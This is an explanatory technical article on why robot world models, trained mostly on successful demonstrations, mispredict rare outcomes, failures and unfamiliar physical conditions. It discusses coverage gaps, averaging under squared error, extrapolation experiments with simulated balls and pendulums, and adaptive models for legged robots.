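# Training data coverage for world models: why learned predictors fail on rare outcomes, failures and varied physical conditions

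## What a world model learns from recorded interaction

A world model predicts future observations or states from past ones and from the actions that a robot or other agent takes. Roboticists train world models on recordings of robots handling objects, then use the models in place of real-world trials, which are slow and can break things. How far the model can be trusted depends on the coverage of its training data, meaning how much of the range of situations, actions, outcomes and physical conditions the recordings contain, and how many examples they contain of each. Most robotics recordings are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task, and a recording is usually kept only if the task succeeded. The training data therefore includes many examples of a robot lifting a cup but very few of it dropping one.

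Take a robot arm whose gripper is about to close on a cup. Cameras supply images of the scene, and a list of motor commands says how the fingers and the arm will move. The model has to produce the images that come next. In symbols, it learns the conditional distribution

p(next observation | past observations, actions),

that is, how likely each possible next view is, given the views so far and the robot's commands. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, use this form, and count the robot's own joint readings as part of the observation. Longer predictions come from repetition: the predicted view goes back in as input, together with the next command. The resulting sequence of steps is a rollout, a word that roboticists also use for a run on a real robot or in an ordinary simulator.

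The actions are the most important part of the formula. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes models that only generate plausible video, and requires a world model to predict how the future changes with what the robot does. By that standard, a generator that shows the cup rising whatever the fingers do is not a world model. Other work uses the term more loosely. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), it refers to three different things in the literature.

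### Planning, testing and training

In planning, a program tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner one photograph of the finished state, such as the gripper closed around the object. The model predicts features (a compressed numerical description of an image) instead of pixels, and the planner searches for the actions whose predicted features best match those of the photograph. On a real arm, the largest model grasped the object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and completed a pick-and-place in 27%. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) had earlier tested this kind of planning on a cup and a box, with arms in two laboratories.

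The second use is testing policies. A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions from what it observes. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes how to test a policy without a robot. The policy receives one real image and outputs some actions, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those predictions. This repeats until the task ends. The results are useful only if success rates in the model track those in reality. Yin and colleagues checked this with 18 policies, running each 20 times in reality and 50 times in their model, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the two success rates.

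The same loop can train a policy if it includes a reward for progress. Yin and colleagues improved a policy entirely inside their world model, and the policy's success rate on the real robot rose by up to 65%.

All of these uses require the model to predict the results of actions that its recordings may not cover. A planner considers closing the fingers two centimetres to the left of the cup, and a half-trained policy may do it. Because a planner searches for the best predicted result, it tends to find the model's errors. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real gripper closes and misses a piece of fruit, while the model, given the same first image and commands, generates a video of a successful grasp. Such a prediction is called a hallucinated success.

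### What average error rewards

World models learn by reducing error. As Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, describe it, training generally minimises the difference between the predicted and the true next state, often as a squared error or as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity that falls during training is an average over the recordings:

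average error = sum over situations of (share of the data) × (error in that situation).

A situation that never occurs in the data adds nothing to the training loss, so the model can predict anything there without being penalized. A rare situation adds very little. Suppose that slipping cups make up one training example in 1,000 and that error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that is completely wrong about every slip adds only 0.001 to its average error. Reducing the error on each of the other 999 examples by 0.002 lowers the average by about twice that amount, and the model can do this in many ways that have nothing to do with slipping, such as rendering the tabletop more sharply. The cup also takes up only a small part of the image. Duan and colleagues score the area around the gripper and the object separately because background pixels can dominate a whole-frame score, and a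 training loss averaged over the whole frame has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues worked with data in which most moments look alike and the unusual ones differ greatly from each other. They warn that standard training overfits the simple patterns and misses the rare contacts.

A model's predictions for a situation absent from its training data depend on how well it generalises, and sometimes it generalises well. Zholus and colleagues measured prediction error on scenes that were absent from training and found that it fell steadily as they used more computation. An arm moves through an unfamiliar kitchen much as it does elsewhere. Resemblance helps less when an unrecorded case looks like a recorded one but ends differently, as when a gripper closes just beside a cup instead of on it.

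In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest why a world model might predict success for an action that should fail, a tendency they call optimism bias. They write the prediction as a product of two factors, one for the futures that the first image alone makes likely and one for whatever the actions add. If every recording that starts with a gripper over a cup ends with the cup in the air, the first factor predicts nearly everything, and the model learns little about the effect of the actions. It then predicts success even when the action should fail. This factorisation is a hypothesis. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that four released models respond weakly to changed actions and make success-like predictions for verified failures, but observing these symptoms does not prove the hypothesis.

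### Three kinds of gap

Recorded interaction lacks most counterfactual actions, which are the actions an operator could have taken from the same starting situation but didn't. For example, operators reach for a cup in only a few sensible ways. More recordings of the same habits do not help, and one proof shows that a model trained on data with one action per situation may not learn the effects of actions at all.

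Whether training data covers an action also depends on how the task is specified to the model. When Zholus and colleagues ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on their robot, it succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but failed every trial in which the instruction was to lift an object. They suspect that the verb "lift" is too rare in its training data. The motion itself can hardly be rare, since every pick-and-place includes a lift. Their own planner takes a goal image instead of a verbal instruction, so the rarity of the word does not affect it.

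A dataset can also include an action but have few or no examples of one of its outcomes. For example, in a thousand recorded attempts to grip a cup, the cup may have slipped only once, or it may have slipped fifty times and someone deleted those recordings.

The remaining gaps concern physical conditions, which may fall outside the recorded range (a cup heavier than any in the data) or be undetectable by the sensors (a cup with a film of oil on it). In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a study of simulated robots, friction ranged from 0.15 to 0.9 and the objects' starting positions varied a little. Of 500 transfer episodes flagged as successful, 238 had actually failed, as had 159 of 500 insertion episodes. These counts show how often a motion can look normal and still fail, but because friction and position varied together, the effect of friction alone is unknown. Cameras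 are poorly suited to detecting such cases, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) argues that a model of contact-rich work has to predict touch as well as images. Sometimes a condition is missing because it was never logged. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, report that they did not log where objects started, and that some objects wore down during data collection.

### Counting slips

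Suppose a cup slips once in 1,000 grasps and a laboratory records 500 independent grasps. The probability that the dataset contains no slips is 0.999^500, or about 61%, and the probability that it contains exactly one, showing one cup from one angle, is about 30%. The laboratory would need about 3,000 grasps for a 95% chance of recording at least one slip. These figures assume independence, but 500 grasps of the same dry cup on the same afternoon largely repeat each other. If the risk of slipping varies from cup to cup or from day to day, the chance of recording no slip is higher than 61%.

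Now make the slip common enough that the data certainly include it. Of grasps that look identical to the cameras, 95% hold and 5% slip. After a hold the cup is 10 cm above the table, and after a slip it is at 0. A model that outputs a single height h and trains on squared error will settle on the h that minimises

0.95 × (h − 10)² + 0.05 × (h − 0)².

The predicted height is 9.5 cm, the weighted average of the possible heights, but the cup is never at that height. In a predicted image, the same averaging produces a nearly solid cup in the gripper and a faint one on the table.

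With absolute error instead of squared error, the best single prediction is the median, 10 cm, which doesn't reflect the slips in one of every twenty grasps in the data. The model of Zholus and colleagues produces a single output and trains on absolute error, so when grasps that slip and grasps that hold can't be distinguished from the images or commands, training pushes it towards predicting a hold every time.

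Models that sample possible futures avoid the problem. Mei and colleagues describe how video prediction moved towards methods that represent chance explicitly, and the diffusion models now widely used start from random noise and can produce a different future on each run. If such a model is calibrated, meaning that its outcomes occur as often as they do in reality, a slip appears in 1 of 20 rollouts on average. A set of 20 rollouts will still contain no slip 36% of the time (0.95^20), which is a reason to run many more before calling a policy safe.

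If the same sampler is trained after someone has deleted the failures, it predicts no slips at all. Its training error doesn't reveal the problem, because the sampler matches its data perfectly. It has learned the distribution of what happens next, given that the recording was kept. If 5% of the original attempts are slips, and a curator keeps every hold but only a fraction k of the slips, the share of slips in the data is 0.05k / (0.95 + 0.05k). Keeping one slip in five therefore lowers the slip rate the model learns from 5% to about 1%.

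Deliberately adding failures to the training data can make a model predict them too often. Duan and colleagues built a training set in which about 20% of the segments are failed or suboptimal, so that models would learn the consequences of bad actions. The added failures don't distort the predicted probabilities when the commands or images reveal the mistake, because the model can tell the bad grasps from the good ones. But when the grasps look identical, a model that samples outcomes after training on 20% slips will predict a dropped cup four times too often if the true slip rate is 5%.

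### Why the recordings show success

People collected most robot data to train policies rather than world models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the usual method, teleoperation, in which a person operates controls linked to the robot while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and the commands. A policy then learns to output the command that the person gave at each moment. This is imitation learning, and it copies whatever is in the recordings, including clumsiness. Discarding failed attempts, such as dropped cups, therefore makes sense when training a policy, but it removes useful evidence for a world model, because a dropped cup is as good evidence about gravity and friction as a lifted one. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also attributes the dominance of successes in open robot datasets to their use for imitation learning.

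The sorting of successful recordings from failures can be thorough. For *RoboMIND*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2024) had staff check recordings frame by frame against eight criteria, which ruled out second attempts at a grasp, collisions before grasping and misplaced objects. They published 107,000 successful recordings and 5,000 failures, including one in which the gripper opened by accident and dropped a carrot. The successor, *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), uses twelve criteria. *RoboBrain* (2025) discards videos of failed tasks on the ground that they hinder learning. *Mind2Act World* (2026) also discards failures when it records a scripted expert in simulation. If an episode falls short of a full score, it is discarded and the expert tries again.

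Failures can also be scarce in recorded data for practical reasons. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023) mentions that failed pouring makes a mess. Resetting the scene after automatic attempts was so awkward that the team collected nearly all of its pouring data by teleoperation, where most trials succeed.

Some datasets include failed episodes. The stated size of *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), a widely used dataset from 13 institutions, is 76,000 successful episodes, but the release also includes roughly 16,000 that operators marked "not successful". Zholus and colleagues list 92,000 DROID episodes in their training mixture, the sum of the two, so their model probably trained on both.

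Demonstrations recorded under human control can differ greatly from what a robot does under a learned policy. Selvaraj and colleagues recorded 600 demonstrations of 12 tabletop tasks, all successful by construction, trained seven kinds of policy on them, and kept every scored attempt. Of the policies' 3,118 attempts, 73% failed, including all 270 attempts at clipping a cable into place. A world model trained only on the 600 demonstrations and then used to test these policies would have to predict mostly failures, with no examples of failure in its training data.

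Including failures in the training data does not ensure that a model predicts outcomes correctly. After training on the mixed data of Duan and colleagues, the model with the best overall score on their main robot got 97 out of 100 for placing the robot's arm correctly across camera views over full episodes, and 60 for getting the physical outcome right. The two scores measure different things on different scales, so the size of the gap means little, but Duan and colleagues conclude from it that a model can follow the arm closely and still be wrong about whether the hand is holding anything.

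### Chance and missing data

A model that predicts a 5% chance that a grasped cup will slip may be exactly right. If grasps with identical sensor readings end differently, no number of further recordings can determine how the next one will end. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data and shrinks as suitable recordings are added. A model should reproduce aleatoric uncertainty in its rollouts, while epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data.

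Whether an outcome looks random or predictable depends partly on the sensors used to record it. If cups slip because they are oily and the cameras can't detect oil, the slips look random in the data. Adding a sensor to the robot's fingertips makes them predictable.

Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to prediction error as computation grew, with a constant term for the "irreducible" error that would remain however much computation they used. On real-robot recordings, the constant was about 0.2. It fell when they changed the last phase of training to use longer rollouts and sharper images. Some of the apparently irreducible error therefore came from the training recipe, and a different set of recordings might well change the constant again.

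One common way to detect missing data is to train several predictors independently and measure how much they disagree. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) uses this disagreement when it chooses between candidate actions. The predictors converge where recordings are dense and can diverge where there are none, so disagreement is a reasonable but imperfect sign that nobody tried an action. It is nearly useless for detecting failures that someone deleted from the data. If every predictor trained on thousands of recorded grasps in which the gripper lifted the cup, they will all predict that the next grasp will succeed.

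## Colliding balls outside the training range

It is hard to identify exactly which situations are missing from real robot recordings, and there is no formula for what should have happened in them. Simulated balls on a blank background avoid both problems. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on such balls and tested them on speeds and sizes left out of the training data. The balls receive no commands, because the opening frames determine everything that follows, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn physics from video but not how it responds to actions.

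The simulated world is 10 units wide. Each video shows a ball moving sideways at constant speed, a ball thrown sideways and falling, or two balls that meet head-on and rebound without losing energy. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. After a collision the first ball's velocity is

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂),

and swapping the labels gives the second ball's. Suppose a ball of radius 1.4 moves right at 2 units per second and meets a ball of radius 0.7 moving left at 3. The larger ball has four times the area and so four times the mass. It stops, and the smaller one flies back at 5. A model that had learned the law would get this right for any pair of sizes and speeds.

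In the training videos, radii ran from 0.7 to 1.5 and starting speeds from 1 to 4. Tests outside that range changed the radii (0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0), the speeds (below 0.8 or 4.5 to 6), or both. Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. They trained the models from scratch, except for a pretrained component that compresses the images. Each model received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29.

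A program scored each generated video by locating each ball at the average position of its coloured pixels, computing its velocity from frame to frame, and averaging the absolute difference from the simulator's velocity. The same procedure gives an error of 0.010 on the true constant-speed videos, which is effectively the best possible score.

### Inside the range, outside it, and new combinations

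*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) tabulates these errors. For the 310-million-parameter model they are:

| Velocity error | 30,000 videos | 300,000 videos | 3 million videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, inside the range | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Constant speed, outside the range | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.427 |
| Collision, inside the range | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
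| Collision, outside the range | 0.270 | 0.173 | 0.161 |

Inside the training range, more data and larger models both reduced the error, and the best constant-speed result was close to the measurement limit. Outside it, the constant-speed error was over 30 times as large, and neither more data nor a 456-million-parameter model reduced it. Kang and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce extrapolation (correct prediction beyond the training range). The collision results support this less firmly, because the 310-million-parameter model's error outside the range fell by 40% as data grew. That error was still ten times the error inside the range, though, and the smallest model's was slightly lower (0.153) with the same 3 million videos.

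Kang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict new combinations of familiar objects. They used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which allows 70 combinations. They set ten aside for testing and trained the 456-million-parameter model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics. As the number of training combinations rose, the share of videos judged to break them fell from 67% to 18% and then 10% on unfamiliar combinations, while it stayed at 2–3% on familiar ones. Model size mattered too, since the share on unfamiliar combinations was 24% for an 89.5-million-parameter model trained on all 60.

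Kang and colleagues credit the improvement to variety rather than volume, but each line-up came with 100,000 videos, so variety and volume grew together. The judges also went by first impressions. A ball that bounced the wrong way but looked believable would pass, so the 10% figure probably excludes some hallucinations.

### Matching the nearest recorded case

Another experiment kept the number of videos at 200,000 and varied only the speeds they contained. In one training set, balls moved at 1.0 to 1.25 or at 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between. If the model is then given three frames of a ball moving at 2, the ball should continue at 2 because nothing pushes it, but the generated ball's speed tends to drift towards one of the two training ranges. If it settles at 1.25, the ball covers about 3.6 units in the remaining 2.9 seconds instead of 5.8. Unlike the half-lifted cup that an averaging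 model predicts, this speed does occur in the training data.

When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap, the model correctly maintained most of the speeds missing from the training data. Restoring some intermediate speeds also helped, even with the same total number of videos. The spacing of the data therefore affected interpolation (prediction between recorded cases) independently of its volume.

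They also cut square holes out of the range of paired starting speeds for the two colliding balls. Where training data surrounded a hole, the error inside it was about as low as elsewhere, but the error was large beyond the outer edge of the data. Each ball's speed inside a surrounded hole still appears in training, paired with different speeds of the other ball, so the model can fill the hole partly by recombining familiar speeds. The wide gap in the constant-speed experiment, where predictions failed, also had data on both sides, but its intermediate speeds were missing from training altogether.

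Kang and colleagues attribute the failures to case matching, in which the model responds to an unfamiliar input by imitating the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. As evidence, they report that a model trained only on speeds of 2.5 to 4 made slower balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirror-image videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left.

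"Most similar" here more plausibly refers to similarity between images, since the slow ball shifts by only 2% of the scene's width over the three opening frames and so gives little sign of its direction. It cannot simply mean closest in velocity, because a ball moving right at 1 is much closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

To find out which features count most in the matching, Kang and colleagues trained models on pairs of features that always occurred together, then tested them with the pairings swapped. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Across all the pairings, colour counted most, followed by size, speed and shape, although the preference for size over speed was slight in a finer-grained test.

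The proposed explanation is that models preserve whichever attribute would take the most pixels to change. Recolouring a ball changes its whole surface, while making it square changes only the corners. A test with red rings and blue balls supports this. Turning a ring into a ball means filling in the middle, which changes more pixels than the usual change of shape, and the models no longer always preserved colour over shape. The usual priority of colour over shape is awkward for robots, because a cup's shape generally matters more to a grasp than its colour. However, tests with flat shapes on a blank background are weak evidence about how models treat cups.

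### Replications and built-in laws

Later work has reproduced this failure. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator and trained a small diffusion model on five kinds of motion at once. The model's average position error rose from 0.086 inside the training range to 0.592 outside it. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar limit for still images. Models drew objects of intermediate sizes correctly 97% of the time, but only 52% of the time for sizes beyond the training range.

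Li and colleagues also built a model that does extrapolate on the simulator, with errors of 0.050 inside the training range and 0.068 outside. It reduces each image to coordinates, measures velocity and acceleration from the first three frames, and adds them up step by step to get the next position. The network learns only how the acceleration changes. For a ball at constant speed that change is zero, so the law of inertia is largely built in before training. When they removed the step-by-step addition and trained on one kind of motion at a time, the gap between the errors inside and outside the range grew from 0.013 to 0.168. Building in the right assumption works for simple balls, but they leave realistic scenes to future work. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* takes a related approach, predicting with programs instead of a diffusion model. With only 10 or 100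 training videos, it beat the diffusion models outside the range.

### Do large pretrained models extrapolate?

Most current video models are pretrained on enormous collections of internet video, so results from small models trained from scratch may not apply to them. Kang and colleagues checked this once, by fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained model, on the constant-speed videos. Its errors were 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, both worse than the 0.014 and 0.358 of their own 89.5-million-parameter model. They attribute this to the difference between internet footage and plain moving balls. The fine-tuned model had not fully learned the speeds inside the training range either, so this is a poor test of what pretraining can do.

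In a stronger test, however, some pretrained models extrapolated in the correct direction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six such models to videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. The training lamps had five pendulum lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. From each generated swing, they calculated the length of a pendulum that would move that way. A model that copied the closest training case would swing the longest lamp as if it were 1.51 metres long. For three of the six models, the calculated length always fell beyond the training range on the correct side, and for a fourth it did so in at least 33 of 36 cases.

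The ability to extrapolate seems to have come from pretraining. Two models trained from scratch on the same videos had about half the error of the best pretrained model on validation cases, but their calculated lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases. When a scene contained three hanging objects, these two models merged the objects into one, because every training video had a single object in the centre.

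This is good evidence against case matching as a general account of video models, but the extrapolation was modest. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the longest test lamp swings only about 8% more slowly than the longest training lamp. By comparison, Kang and colleagues' fastest balls were 50% faster than any starting speed in their training data. The pretrained models had also probably processed many videos of swinging objects, so the test lengths may not have been outside everything they had learned from, even though they were outside the range of the lamp videos. Kang and colleagues trained from scratch to avoid this uncertainty. The source of the ability may not matter much to someone who only needs good predictions, unless the task involves something that internet video rarely shows.

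The lamp study also tested a rare condition. A pendulum released from angle θ (in radians) has a period of approximately

T₀(1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is its period for very small swings. Going from 10° to 60° lengthens the period by about 7%. Only 1% of the training clips contained swings beyond 45°, yet five of the six models slowed down correctly when they first received two seconds of a real swing. From a single image of a lamp held at 60°, only one model did so, and not on every run. Two others left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air every time. A model can therefore have learned how something moves and still fail to predict the motion from an unfamiliar starting point.

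Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for physical knowledge inside pretrained models instead of in their output. Using Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls, they accurately read a ball's starting position and speed from the models' internal activity. This is weak evidence that the models represent gravity, because both quantities are visible in the video. Esmati and colleagues caution that reading out such information does not show that a model represents a law.

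Pretrained models do much worse when the physical conditions come from a written prompt. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models an image and a description that specified gravity, friction or speed. It then simulated each scene with many values of the specified quantity to find the one that best matched the generated motion. When prompted with the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², one model produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's gravity. Across the ten models, the correlation between requested and generated gravity was close to zero.

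Fine-tuning on 72,000 simulated videos with varied gravity, friction and speed reduced the errors, even for types of interaction left out of the fine-tuning data. But according to *Apple-π* (2026), current video models do worse when several physical laws apply in turn than when only one does, because each stage must start from the result of the one before.

As of late 2026, small models trained from scratch still fail well outside their training range unless their design includes the relevant law, while some large pretrained models can go a little beyond the range of the data used to adapt them. The best evidence that pretrained models can do this concerns smooth, continuous swinging. When the lamp researchers trained one of their models on a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the generated block lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost on impact. They suggest that impacts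 are harder to learn because they are so brief. Grasping a cup also depends on brief contacts.

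## A six-legged robot on unfamiliar ground

The speeds and sizes of the simulated balls were visible in the opening frames of each video. Many other physical conditions, such as friction, mass, payload, wear and damage, change what an action does but may not be visible in a single image. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opaque bottle, which looks the same whether or not it contains water but responds differently to the same push.

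Call the hidden condition c. If s is the current state and a is the action, the next state s′ follows the distribution p(s′ | s, a, c). A model that receives only s and a can at best learn

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c p(c | s, a) p(s′ | s, a, c).

This is an average over the hidden conditions, weighted by how often each one accompanied that state and action in the training data.

Suppose the same push slides a box 2 cm on rubber and 10 cm on ice, and the two floors look the same on camera. If half the recorded pushes were on each floor, a model trained on squared error again predicts the average, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 cm, which is wrong on both. If nine in ten were on rubber, the model predicts 2.8 cm, and a box on ice slides more than three times that far.

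A model that samples outcomes avoids this error for a single push but can still make wrong predictions over several. The floor stays the same between pushes, so two pushes move a real box either 4 cm or 20 cm. If the model samples 2 cm or 10 cm separately for each push, half of its rollouts end at 12 cm, which never happens with the real box.

If one push slides the box 10 cm, the floor is ice and the next push will also move it 10 cm. So a robot can often discover a hidden condition by acting, provided its model can use the result.

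### Updating a model from recent experience

*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration on a real robot. The robot was small and fast, with six legs and two motors, one for the three legs on each side. An action was a pair of target speeds for the motors. The model used no images and predicted 24 numbers, including the robot's position, orientation, motor readings and battery voltage. *Learning Image-Conditioned Dynamics Models for Control of Under-actuated Legged Millirobots* (2017), by some of the same researchers, had used camera images of the terrain, but these can't show a payload or a worn joint.

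Nagabandi and colleagues used meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from new data. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Take M consecutive steps from a recording, along with the K steps that came straight after them.
2. Update the model's weights θ once to fit the M steps better: θ′ = θ + ψ∇L, where L is the average log-likelihood of those steps and ψ is the size of the update.
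3. Measure how well the updated weights θ′ predict the next K steps.
4. Adjust the original weights θ to reduce that later error. The general algorithm adjusts ψ as well.

This procedure favours starting weights that predict well after one update, even if they predict poorly before it. In the box example, the model could start from a prediction of 6 cm. After a slide of 10 cm, one update on squared error changes the prediction to 6 + 2ψ(10 − 6), which is 10 when ψ = 0.5. In a neural network, an update that corrects one prediction can make others worse, so the starting weights matter as well as the size of the update. The method doesn't require labels for the conditions, only that they stay the same throughout each short segment.

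While the robot runs, the program updates the weights θ on the last M steps. It uses the updated model to compare random sequences of actions, and the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence. The program records the result, resets the weights to θ and repeats the process. Adaptation takes less than a second, but it uses only the last M steps.

The training data contained about 30 minutes of movement each on carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot received random commands, except when a safety program kept it inside the test area. Nagabandi and colleagues compared the adaptive model with two ordinary models, one that never changed and one that updated at every step without having been trained to do so.

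On the three familiar surfaces, adaptation made little difference. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, the fixed model followed the path more closely in six, the adaptive model in five, and they tied in one. The averaging problem was evidently mild here, perhaps because the robot's speed and motor readings already carried some information about the ground.

The test conditions included a missing leg, new terrains and slopes, a payload to pull, and errors in the robot's estimate of its own pose, none of which occurred in training. The adaptive model clearly outperformed both alternatives, and it kept the robot from drifting after it lost a leg and from sliding sideways down a slope. The ordinary model that also updated on recent data performed poorly, which suggests that it needed training in how to use that data.

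In simulation, the adaptive model sometimes beat even a fixed model trained on unlimited data from the test environment. In one such test, a robot ran over floating blocks that each responded differently underfoot. Even with more data from the same blocks, a fixed model could not have determined which kind of block the robot had just stepped on.

### Varying the physics in simulation

Many roboticists avoid relying on real data by training policies in a simulator that changes friction, mass and other parameters from run to run, a method called domain randomisation. The simulator must be able to represent the relevant condition, and the range of parameter values must include it. The wider the range, the more conditions the policy has to cope with without knowing which one applies. According to *Physical AI* (2026), ranges that are too broad produce cautious policies, and a range that includes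 the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) infers the condition instead. Another survey with the main title *Physical AI* (2026) describes its two stages. First, a walking policy trains in simulation with a compact description of the true conditions as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate that description from recent states and actions. On a real four-legged robot, the network weights stay fixed and only the estimate changes. RMA therefore needs training runs under many conditions, the simulator's true values for them, and movements that those conditions visibly affect.

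Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared these approaches on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. Narrow randomisation covered payloads up to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2, while wide randomisation covered payloads up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05. The tests used a 15 kg payload and, separately, a friction coefficient of 0.25. Their own method trains a dynamics model in simulation, adjusts it using about 30 minutes of data from the new condition, and then improves the policy inside the model. The success rates in a second simulator were:

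| Method | Information about the new condition | 15 kg payload | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | None | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | None | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with the wide range | Recent movements | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with fitted mass and friction | About 30 minutes of data | 96% | 0% |
| Adapted dynamics model | About 30 minutes of data | 97% | 99% |

Wide randomisation received zeros partly because its policy stayed stable by crouching and walking on its knees, which counted as failure. Fitting the simulator's parameters worked for the payload but gave a friction estimate of 0.89 instead of 0.25. RMA had a harder task than the adapted model because it received no recordings from the test condition in advance.

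On the real robot, the policy trained with narrow randomisation failed all five trials under each condition. After adaptation, it succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oiled ground.

The variety of the data mattered as well as its source. When Dai and colleagues trained a dynamics model on recordings of only one policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy, under which the robot immediately collapsed in the simulator. The model hallucinated this success because the recordings lacked the relevant actions, even though they came from the right physical condition. With the total fixed at 40,000 steps, collecting data from 320 policies instead of one raised the final policy's normalised score from 0.15 to 0.90.

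### Conditions far from those in the data

Suppose the box now stands on wet ice, where the same push moves it 30 cm. A model that can only classify the surface as rubber or ordinary ice will classify it as ordinary ice and predict 10 cm. Further pushes will increase the probability it assigns to ordinary ice, but its prediction will still be 20 cm short.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, prove a general version of this result. For a model that recognises which training condition it is in, they show that

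prediction error ≤ recognition error + best matching error.

The recognition error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of observed steps. The best matching error is the distance between the new condition and the closest one the model has learned, and it doesn't shrink as T grows.

A model can also learn the new dynamics from what it observes, without matching them to a known condition. The bound for this has no term for the error of the best match, but it requires far more experience. The proof assumes discrete states and evenly spread observations. With 100 states and 10 actions, the guarantee applies at 95% confidence only after about 45 million steps. Real models may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

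Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated cart balancing a pole, varying gravity, the two masses and the pole's length. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 combinations of these values, with similar amounts of data. The model trained on 8,000 combinations from a wide range predicted unfamiliar cart-poles best. Another model, trained on 8,000 combinations from a narrow range, did only about as well as one trained on 16 from the wide range, so the spread of conditions mattered as well as their number. But the best model needed more than ten observed steps to overtake the model trained on four combinations.

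Nagabandi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models of a simulated arm on equal amounts of data with different ranges of disturbing force. The model trained on the widest range adapted best, and the one trained with no disturbances adapted worst. Three models trained on intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a force outside all three ranges, so adaptation doesn't stop abruptly at the limit of the training range.

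Some changes are unlike anything in the training conditions. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), a method that searches for simulator parameters that reproduce a robot's behaviour fails badly when a joint breaks, because no valid combination of parameters describes the broken joint. If conditions change partway through the recent history, RMA mixes evidence from before and after the change and infers conditions in between, which brings back the averaging problem.

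### Adaptive world models in 2025 and 2026

Recent world models apply these ideas to images. Luo and colleagues' model compresses a short clip of a robot interacting with a scene into a single vector that guides all later predictions. During training, the clip and the events to predict come from different recordings made under the same physical condition. Developers don't need to know the friction or mass, but they need to know which recordings share a physical condition, and many datasets may lack that information.

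Training used 135 simulated configurations per task, and testing used 15 others. Planning success rose from 44% to 80% on a task where a robot had to bounce a ball off a table of unknown springiness into a cup, and from 27% to 56% on one where it had to slide a puck of unknown mass, friction and drag to a target. The clip has to include contact or motion that reveals the condition, so a clip of a puck at rest would not help.

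In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a model in a grid world where hidden rules changed what each movement command did. After training on single rules, the model predicted the effects of new pairs of those rules with 31.6% accuracy, which rose to 69.3% when it was given 256 observed transitions. Outdated experience can also reduce accuracy. In a related test, accuracy was 31.8% with no observed transitions and 22.0% with transitions recorded under the wrong rule.

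Other researchers update the weights, as Nagabandi and colleagues did. *AdaJEPA* (2026) repeats the cycle of planning, acting and updating with a model that works on images. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep the updates from one episode to the next. They trained models under one set of dynamics per task and then changed those dynamics, for example by delaying the motors or altering contact. After 500 episodes, prediction error fell by an average of 83% across eight such changes. A model can adapt without training on varied conditions, but it needs far more experience than the few moments available to the six-legged robot.

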